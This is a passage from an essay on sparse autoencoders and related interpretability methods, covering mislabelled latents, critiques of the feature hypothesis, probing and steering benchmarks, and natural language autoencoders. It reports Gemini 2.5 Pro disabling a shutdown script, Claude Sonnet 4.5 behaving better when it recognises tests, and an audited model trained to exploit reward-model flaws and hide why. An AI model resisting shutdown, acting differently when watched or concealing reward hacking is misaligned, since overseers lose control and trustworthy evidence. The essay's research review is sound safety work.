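How representative are well-behaved examples? In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They used public SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 latents each. Another language model had written a short label for each latent.

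The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When asked to continue "My favorite drink is", the model normally chose a margarita, but it chose coffee when the latent was turned up.

Other latents fit their labels less well. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down strongly and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled as being about Morocco responded to "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals". One that was supposedly about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was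 active on more than 96% of all tokens.

The labels were also poor at telling similar latents apart. Five latents in layer 18 had labels related to coffee, such as café culture or coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and compared how strongly the five latents responded, after adjusting for differences in how strongly each one generally fires. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

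Steering was erratic too. Turning up a tennis latent a little changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger push produced tennis. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the comparison shows only one short text per setting, and almost any disturbance might tip a model from one popular sport to another. The results for "coff" and "mor" don't have this problem, and they are a direct challenge to the pluralist, because a category that contains both coffee and coffins is a bad one for most purposes.

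Ronge and colleagues said their examples weren't representative, but argued that a few easily found failures should already worry anyone who wants to rely on SAEs for safety. That seems right, but it leaves open how common the failures are. The random samples drawn by Anthropic's researchers are better evidence on this than the examples either side chose, though they mostly compare latents with neurons, which is a weak standard.

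Defenders of going ahead can fairly reply that the same kind of empirical work found these failures, and that noticing such problems doesn't require a definition of a feature. Ronge and colleagues needed only public SAEs, some test sentences and the steering technique they were testing. Earlier SAE papers had reported similar problems. Gao and colleagues warned of an "illusion" of interpretability and described a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that just mentions the word "stop" is much too broad, but it can still score highly.

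Working out what has gone wrong is harder. Ronge and colleagues used a criterion from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben: a part of a model represents a human concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. The "coff" latent fails this test for coffee. But Llama reads and writes tokens, and by layer 29 of 32 it is close to choosing the next one, so a variable for "coff" could well be useful at that point. If features are the variables of the network's algorithm, the SAE may have found a real one and the labelling model may have misdescribed it. A pluralist can correct the label and carry on. On the provisional view, a case like this should help researchers decide which notion of a feature to keep, but it doesn't because the latent's behaviour fits both accounts.

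Under the provisional view, researchers will also change how they look for features as they learn more about them. This happened more slowly than the pace of publication suggests. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that some features are curved surfaces, or manifolds, with more than one dimension. Templeton and colleagues still called this "quite plausible" in 2024, after training SAEs up to 256 times larger than the biggest of the year before. Those SAEs still assigned one direction to each latent. The experiments had raised a good question about what features are, but researchers could build the next dictionary without answering it.

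## The case that the missing definition held the work back

Critics of this history doubt that the question of what a feature is ever stayed open. An SAE with one direction per latent builds in the definition that a feature is a single direction, and anyone who reads the latents as the model's features has accepted that definition. The critics complain that researchers relied on it for years without examining it.

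### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made this objection in August 2024 in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and keeps "feature" for whatever the network might be representing. One can then ask whether features are atoms, a question that makes little sense if "feature" already means a direction.

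Smith accepted the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that some features are atoms. The strong form is that all or nearly all features are atoms. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong form with what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom has a single meaning people can grasp by looking at that atom alone. If both are true, a long enough list of labelled atoms describes everything the network computes. Someone worried about a dangerous model could then check each entry, a strategy Elhage and colleagues had suggested. Smith thought the strong form and the monosemanticity assumption were both probably false.

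An atom in a network could have a precise job without corresponding to anything in the network's input or output, like the counter in many computer programs that records how often a loop has run. A researcher looking at the texts that activate such an atom would see no pattern and would probably write it off as uninterpretable. Smith saw something a little like this in small language models. Certain SAE latents seemed to mark a noun as singular or plural when the models processed relative clauses, but the texts that activated those latents most strongly suggested that they stood for something narrower.

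Few researchers stated the strong hypothesis, so Smith had to infer it from their work. Researchers graded latents by whether someone could explain them from example texts, which is a fair test of an SAE only if the network's real units have meanings that can be explained that way. They also argued that there must be many more features to find, because models can recall many facts for which nobody had found a latent. This follows only if a model needs a separate feature for each fact it can recall. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between what a system represents explicitly and what is tacit in its behavior. For example, when the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move after a long search through later positions, it may have no variable that represents the reason for the choice.

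Some researchers did publish a strong version of this view. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one in which a model's activations are sparse sums of features from a single large dictionary. As late as October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* described SAEs as based on the idea that any activation vector has a unique decomposition of this kind. Smith calls the view "SAE realism" and remembers it as extremely widespread, though rarely spelled out.

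Smith also came to think that the essay had been too cautious. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature comes to respond to that concept, and citing another feature only raises the same question again. Smith thinks this probably refutes the strong hypothesis. It is certainly a problem for anyone who treats a list of features as an explanation of how a model works. But one could accept the argument and still believe that the model's variables are all atoms and that the circuits between them explain how it works. Smith finds that position more defensible but is still sceptical of it.

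These arguments don't count against using SAEs to find examples of what a model represents. Smith, who was working on SAEs at the time, wrote that they could be useful even if the strong hypothesis was false. If the hypothesis did damage, it mainly hurt plans that needed a complete list of what a model represents.

### What activations leave out

A standard SAE learns only from a layer's activations. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, and others have argued that activations alone aren't enough to find the units a network computes with.

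A hypothetical model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers encode the request as fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and the remaining layers draw a picture from those numbers. If researchers train an SAE on the later layers, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, its latents will probably stand for individual animals, such as giraffes and elephants. A larger dictionary will add entries like "fat giraffe". Each latent will be easy to interpret, but the later layers have no variable for giraffes. They would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers appropriately, even if no unicorn had appeared in training, and a researcher who had only the list of animals couldn't have predicted that.

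The SAE learns animals for the same reason that it learns red cubes rather than redness and cubeness. Only one animal is active at a time, while most of the fifty numbers are active at once. Defenders reply that a language model does a huge number of different things, but only a few of them on any one input. A dictionary of limited size has to cover them all, so it may do better to use fifty latents for animals than a thousand. This reply is good for small dictionaries, but it gets weaker as dictionaries grow, and researchers were making them as large as they could.

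Chughtai and Bushnaq argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that decomposing activations is likely to give researchers "features of the activations", which capture statistical patterns in the activations, when they want "features of the model", the variables the model uses in its computation. Some of the patterns come from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that in practice always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. The curve will show up in the activations even though the network doesn't use it.

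Other patterns are by-products of the computation. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The next layer reads one weighted combination of their activations, which is close to x² and corresponds to a single direction in a ten-dimensional space. The activations also vary along directions that nothing reads, and the SAE's loss penalises errors there just as heavily. In this small example, the output weights show which direction is the right one. But a real MLP layer might have 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups of ten, and then one can no longer find the right directions just by looking at the weights.

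In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader recovered the right direction in the small example from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed slightly. This supports the post's argument, because gradients contain information about how the rest of the network uses the activations. Another reader questioned whether the mismatch matters. If an SAE has a latent for "red square" and the model uses "red" and "square" separately, researchers have still learned which concepts are present, which would be a great advance on examining neurons. The reply was that the same defence applies to neurons, since the model's features are all combinations of neurons too, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to find which combinations the model uses. The post's defenders agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which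 was why the title said "may be".

Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, goes further and argues that for some models no dictionary is correct. Suppose a thousand animal directions lie in a fifty-dimensional space, and that fifty attribute directions span the same space. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read furriness, perhaps to work out whether someone with allergies is in trouble. The model then uses both kinds of variable. But the sum over animals already equals the whole activation vector, and so does the sum over attributes:

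a = Σ cᵢfᵢ (1,000 animals) = Σ c′ⱼf′ⱼ (50 attributes)

A dictionary with both sets at full strength would therefore reconstruct 2a. Halving every coefficient fixes the total, but the coefficients then no longer match the values that the circuits read. Using only one set doesn't work either, because a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections if the dictionary contains only animals, and the elephant lookup has fifty if it contains only attributes.

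Several readers objected that a model like this has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes that tend to occur together. Bushnaq answered that the bundle matters because some circuits single it out. He suspects that such cases are common in language models but gives no measurements. The example shows that even if every feature is a single number that the network can read off along a direction, the activations may not be a sum of the features.

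### Vehicle and content

Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which can mean either the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, or what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow philosophers' terms for the two, calling the first the vehicle of the representation and the second its content.

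The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that *Toy Models of Superposition* uses "feature" both for something in the picture and for something in the network. It uses the first sense when it describes some neurons as responding to a single feature, and the second when it says that curve detectors "are a feature". Readers can usually tell which sense a writer means.

The ambiguity can mislead people about the London boroughs for which Anthropic's largest SAE had no latent. Claude could list these boroughs, so it represents them, but it may not have a separate part for each one that a bigger SAE could find. The question "How many features are missing?" conflates the number of things the model knows about with the number of parts it uses to represent them. Once researchers separate the two, they can study each, and they are less likely to mistake a list of what the model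 knows for a count of the latents still to find.

But the distinction doesn't settle whether the vehicle in the drawing model is the giraffe direction or the fifty numbers. One has to study the later layers to choose between them.

Williams and colleagues think that conceptual work of this kind speeds up experiments, and their best example concerns introspection. Early studies tested only whether language models describe themselves accurately. Philosophers pointed out that a model might do this from general knowledge about systems like itself, with no special access to its own states. Later experimenters therefore used a better control, testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs does. The paper has no equally clear example involving features.

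Williams and colleagues also give little support to people who want one correct definition. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and they suggest that feature splitting may seem like a problem only to those who assume it does. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without deciding which level is the real one. This position is close to the pluralist defence of going ahead without an agreed definition, but Williams and colleagues also want researchers to say which kind of thing they are looking for.

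### The argument in premises

Put together, the case against going ahead without a definition looks something like this:

1. Training an SAE assumes a definition of a feature.
2. Nobody had shown that networks fit the definition.
3. The usual measures of success could not reveal a misfit.
4. So the misfit came to light late, after a great deal of work had relied on it.

The design of an SAE builds in assumptions about features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the encoder determines what shape of region in activation space each latent can respond to. A latent can specialise in one concept only if the concept's examples fill a region of that shape, so different designs suit different arrangements of concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) says that standard SAEs are built on the assumption that concepts are directions, and other methods of the same family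 on the assumption that they are points. The way SAEs read features adds another assumption. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that activations are sums of feature directions and that a linear operation can recover each feature from them. The first can hold without the second. If at most k of m features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them all, provided that the decoder may be nonlinear. An SAE's encoder is a linear step followed by a threshold or a similarly simple function, so SAEs also need something close to the second claim to be true.

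But researchers can use a tool without believing the assumptions built into it, just as people fit straight lines to data they know is slightly curved. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the guiding idea of SAEs as fairly clear, and says it assumes only that networks store at least some features as directions. The first premise is therefore too strong. Researchers commit themselves to the assumptions when they treat the latents as a list of the model's features, or treat a larger dictionary as more complete.

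Defenders reasonably answer the second premise by pointing out that toy models and causal interventions were real tests that could have failed. Elhage and colleagues could have found that their small networks never stored more features than dimensions. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent could have done nothing or produced gibberish. Neither experiment failed, and the causal interventions show that many directions in real models have specific effects.

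But the toy models and interventions tested the weak hypothesis. The toy models could show only that superposition was possible. The interventions were on latents that someone had picked out, and success on those is weak evidence about the rest. As with the eggs and cubes, a successful intervention also doesn't distinguish the model's variables from combinations of them. Even a single success can mislead, because *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing activations within a chosen subspace can have exactly the intended effect on behaviour by activating a normally dormant parallel pathway.

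In a comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith agreed that it is hard to design an experiment that tests the linear hypothesis in isolation, and thought that doing so should perhaps be a higher priority. It was hard partly because the hypothesis was vague. Anyone who found a case that didn't fit could rescue the hypothesis by widening the meaning of "feature". Engels and colleagues presented such a case in their work on features with more than one dimension. In response, Anthropic's researchers conceded on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish their interpretability work, that some of their writing on linear representation had been unclear, and they reconsidered what the term should mean. One could see this as changing the hypothesis to protect it from counterevidence, or as the healthy revision of a concept that defenders of going ahead had promised.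 It would have been easier to tell which it was if the hypothesis had been stated precisely beforehand.

The third premise has the best evidence, most of it from 2026. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations that satisfied the SAE's assumptions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

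When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably the case in language models, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%. The usual measure of reconstruction therefore didn't distinguish between SAEs that differed about fivefold in how many features they had found. It missed these errors even though the definition was true by construction, so researchers can hardly rely on it to discover that the definition is false.

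Korznikov and colleagues then used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random or nearly so. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, against 0.72. One of the restricted versions could still learn a lot, however. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. That is a large similarity in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within a few hundredths of zero. The comparison still shows that these scores can't distinguish a dictionary that training was free to shape from one that it could only adjust.

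Other measures also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Two of the tests check whether switching off selected latents removes one concept while leaving others alone. At some settings, both gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. When Chanin compared four SAEs of very different kinds, the rankings from different measures broadly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.44. When the four differed in only one setting, the correlation was 0.08, and on several measures the winner depended on the random seed. Researchers improve SAEs through many comparisons between versions that differ only slightly, so they may have spent considerable effort on improvements that weren't real.

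"Could not reveal a misfit" is still an overstatement. One of Chanin's six measures, which uses 113 classification datasets, held up reasonably well. Researchers had also tested SAEs on artificial data since 2022, typically with about two features per dimension. They could have made the test harder from the start by using more features, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 32 per dimension.

The conclusion that the misfit came to light late is only partly right, because the objections came early. Bricken and colleagues raised both feature splitting and curved features in the first large SAE paper, in 2023, and Smith's essay appeared ten months later. But it took until 2026 for careful audits to show how little the standard scores could establish. An agreed definition might not have made those audits happen sooner, since Korznikov and colleagues stipulated what a feature was in their artificial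 data and didn't need anyone else to accept that definition.

### Three different complaints

Critics often say that the field lacked a definition, that it had the wrong one, and that it couldn't tell whether it was succeeding, as though these were the same complaint. Taken literally, the first two are inconsistent. If SAE research relied on a tacit definition, then it had a definition, though not one that people had written down and agreed on.

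The lack of an explicit definition mostly causes trouble when people compare results. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For example, an automatically written label for a latent can predict when the latent is active on new text, but it doesn't establish what the latent does in the model. Naming the estimand takes little effort and doesn't require the whole field to agree. It can also show in advance that the data can't answer a question. If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, the method that Joshi and colleagues discuss can't separate them, however clearly the researcher defines both.

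Smith and Bushnaq argue that the tacit definition was wrong. If they are right, writing it down would not have been enough. Researchers would also have needed evidence against it and a better method, perhaps one that starts from a model's weights, as Bushnaq proposes. A mistaken definition is a serious problem for someone who wants the variables of the model's algorithm or a complete list of its features, but it matters much less to an auditor who uses latents to decide which texts to read next.

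The lack of a criterion of success is a separate problem from the missing definition. In the artificial data, the definition was exact and correct, yet a researcher who looked only at the reconstruction scores would not have known that most of the features were missing. An agreed definition of a feature in language models would not solve this problem unless it came with a way to check individual cases.

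Of the three, this complaint probably explains most of the wasted effort. In 2024, Gao et al. and Templeton et al. both admitted that they couldn't tell whether a better loss meant better features, and later researchers kept choosing between designs using scores that were often little better than noise. But this complaint also gives the least support to the view that a definition had to come first. The teams that searched for a hidden objective could tell whether they had found it because someone had planted it, and they didn't need to agree on what a feature was.

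## The case for judging interpretability by its uses

The researchers who ran the hidden-objective audit had planted the objective themselves, so they could check which teams had found it. Most SAE research had no such check, and some researchers have concluded that interpretability work should always have one. They would pick a task that matters, compare every method that might work on it and keep the best, without first settling what a feature is.

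### Starting from a task

The main statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its projects now start from a real goal, such as catching a future model that schemes against its developers. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model, where success would be real progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. The team doesn't think all of this work counts as mechanistic interpretability, and doesn't think the label matters.

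One of its projects concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

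The team's main example did involve the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic took a vector associated with recognising tests and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple technique, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for such purposes. Lindsey's group did not have to decide whether recognising a test is one feature or many.

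The DeepMind team judged its own past work by the same standard. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It now considered that measure a mistake, because nobody could say how much a somewhat lower reconstruction error mattered. The team had learned much more from comparing SAEs with other methods on practical tasks.

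### Detecting harmful requests

Lewis Smith, who had criticised the strong feature hypothesis seven months earlier, reported one such comparison in March 2025 with Rajamanoharan and other colleagues at DeepMind. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in activation space from labelled examples. It can draw on every dimension of the activations, so the researchers expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the examples. They thought a probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on meaningful concepts and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

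They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The harmful requests came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in the text. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful requests harmless. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

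The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A linear probe given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts.

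It is hard to say why the SAEs lost. Perhaps the model has no simple concept of harmful intent, and the SAEs were working as intended. Perhaps it has one and the SAEs failed to learn it. Or perhaps the latents captured the accidental patterns just as well as the meaningful ones, which would give a short list of latents no advantage. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues weren't sure that even a perfect SAE should have won, but they argued that the result counted against SAEs as a practical tool whatever the reason. This is fair for choosing a tool, but someone who wants to build a better SAE needs to know which explanation is right and can't learn that from this test.

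The team cut back its research on SAEs after this and several similar results elsewhere. It said that current SAEs were far from capturing a set of true concepts inside the model, and that it was unclear whether such concepts exist.

### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task could have been a poor fit for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 tasks. Each was a yes-or-no question about a short text, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including ordinary logistic regression (a kind of linear probe) and a small neural network.

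With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore picked the best method for each dataset on a validation set and measured it on fresh data, with and without SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes are useful, including them should raise the average score. With plenty of balanced data, the researchers picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average fell slightly.

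SAEs had a better chance of helping when the data were poor, since ready-made concepts should be most useful when there is little to learn from. The researchers tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, and sets in which one answer made up as little as 5% of the examples. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. The researchers also flipped up to half of the labels at random and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no gain. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the SAE probe often did worse.

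They looked into one of these failures, in which a probe had to detect the phrase "living room". Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the altered texts by 0.024, so irrelevant latents were part of the problem, as the DeepMind team had also suspected.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the same researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative, and then the advantage disappeared. For example, Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, which came from taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues matched the performance of such SAE probes with a better ordinary probe that also used the whole text.

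The two studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both, and both studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B and a family of SAEs that DeepMind had trained for it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. The evidence that current SAEs provide poor inputs for classifiers seems strong.

### Steering towards a concept

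Steering is a more natural use for SAEs, since their best-known demonstration was steering a chatbot to claim it was the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well different methods can make a model include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Barez and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that prompting a model for the desired output often outperforms methods that change its internals.

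*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly reverses this and argues that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen built a procedure that uses labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept and to describe what it does. With these latents, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. Even the parts of the procedure that rely only on interpretability chose latents whose effects matched their labels surprisingly well.

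This suggests that many of the directions were good but people had been using bad labels to choose them, which fits what Ronge and colleagues found with coffee and coffins. But a researcher with labelled examples of a concept could compute a steering vector directly from them, without training an SAE. The result therefore strengthens the case for using SAEs to describe the model more than the case for using them to steer it.

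### Looking for what nobody expected

All of these tests begin with a concept that somebody has chosen. Defenders of SAEs can object that the point of an SAE is to work without a list of concepts. If a researcher already knows what to look for, a probe is the obvious tool. An SAE might help when a model does something strange and nobody knows why.

The critics at DeepMind largely agree. They call SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, which needs no labelled examples, and list cases where this worked. For instance, SAEs revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about the person or thing under discussion. The team thinks that once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it.

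Something similar happened in the harmful-requests project. While looking at the latents that best separated the two datasets, the researchers noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks, and they found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned up the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe to win. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their datasets, but they could also find them without an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responds to most strongly. That method still requires a labelled dataset to train the probe, which someone investigating an unexplained behaviour may not have.

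Discovery is harder to score than classification because a list of striking discoveries doesn't show how often researchers found nothing, or how often a simpler method would have found the same thing. Audits with a planted answer avoid this problem, which is why DeepMind's team recommends them as proxy tasks. Lindsey's group, whose work the team admires, instead follows its curiosity until it understands a behaviour, and finds objective tasks useful mainly for checking the result.

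### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method of discovery that doesn't produce a list of features at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, keep the basic idea of an SAE. But where an SAE describes an activation vector with a few active latents, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes it in a few paragraphs of English and then rebuilds the vector from them. (Kantamneni is the researcher who had led the probing study the year before.)

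An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes a text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and outputs a vector AR(z). Training makes the following error small, on average over many activations:

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

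The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to h. The verbalizer's output consists of separate words, which can't be changed slightly, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like the ones that led to a smaller error.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets. The NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60% to 80% after the full training. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions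 got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They then repeated the experiment with the rhyming couplet about a rabbit on Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

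An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's texts kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began and before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is better evidence than the poem, because the training examples exist whether or not the NLA's texts are reliable.

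### An audit with and without the tool

To measure how useful this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden objective. Its makers had trained it on documents about an invented study that listed 52 preferences reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training had taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason. In the new audit, the investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent won if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

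Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found text that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other odd behaviours.

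This was the kind of test that defenders of SAEs had asked for, and the SAEs did badly, though they were at some disadvantage. The researchers trained both tools on generic text that didn't mention the invented study, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on documents about the study. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with SAEs trained on such documents.

The NLA had other help. The researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had found signs of the objective, and NLAs at a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also adjusted the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. Even with this help, agents with an NLA failed at least 85% of the time. A simple search did better where possible. Agents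 that could search only the model's pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them.

### Fluent text that may be false

NLAs often make things up. The text for the rabbit poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such statements against the original inputs and found that general themes were right more often than details. Given a passage about Korean royal records, for example, the NLA might name a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur in the texts for several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

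Readers can catch an invented detail, such as a jacket, by checking the prompt. Claims about what the model is computing are much harder to check, and they are the reason to use an NLA. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE latent or a linear probe applies a simple formula to the activations, which leaves much less room for invention.

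The problem matters most when NLAs are used to find out whether a model recognises a test without saying so, which is one of their main uses. Anthropic reports that the texts showed signs of this on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check these measurements, the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and the signs became less common or stayed the same. But a verbalizer that only guessed from the subject matter would probably also mention tests less often after this change. In a better check, they left the prompts alone and changed the model's activations. The signs increased when they added a vector for "this is a test" and decreased when they subtracted it, as expected. This shows that the NLA can detect the vector, though it doesn't establish what the 26% means. The researchers recommend using the figures only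 for comparison.

A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, concludes that NLAs fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the text. That conclusion seems too harsh when NLAs are used to generate ideas, since an investigator can test the ideas by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian answers. The objection is reasonable when an investigator relies on the text alone.

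### The reply from those who want full understanding

Nanda, whose team wrote the pragmatic manifesto, once hoped for much more. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants to fully understand how neural networks work, and the essay gives two main reasons to pursue that goal.

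First, partial evidence can mislead. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values at a time and guessing what happened in between. When they switch to a debugger that shows the program's whole state, they may find that many of their assumptions were wrong. Second, future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. Developers who know why a safety measure works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. A commenter added that pragmatic tools may have limited potential, because using a signal to improve a model also favours models that evade the signal.

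Gao doesn't think the lack of a definition is holding the work back. There is no watertight definition of "full understanding", but there are demanding tests. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so Gao proposes starting with weaker tests and gradually making them stricter. The two camps therefore agree that work can go ahead without a definition, but disagree about whether to measure success by a method's usefulness or by how completely it explains the network.

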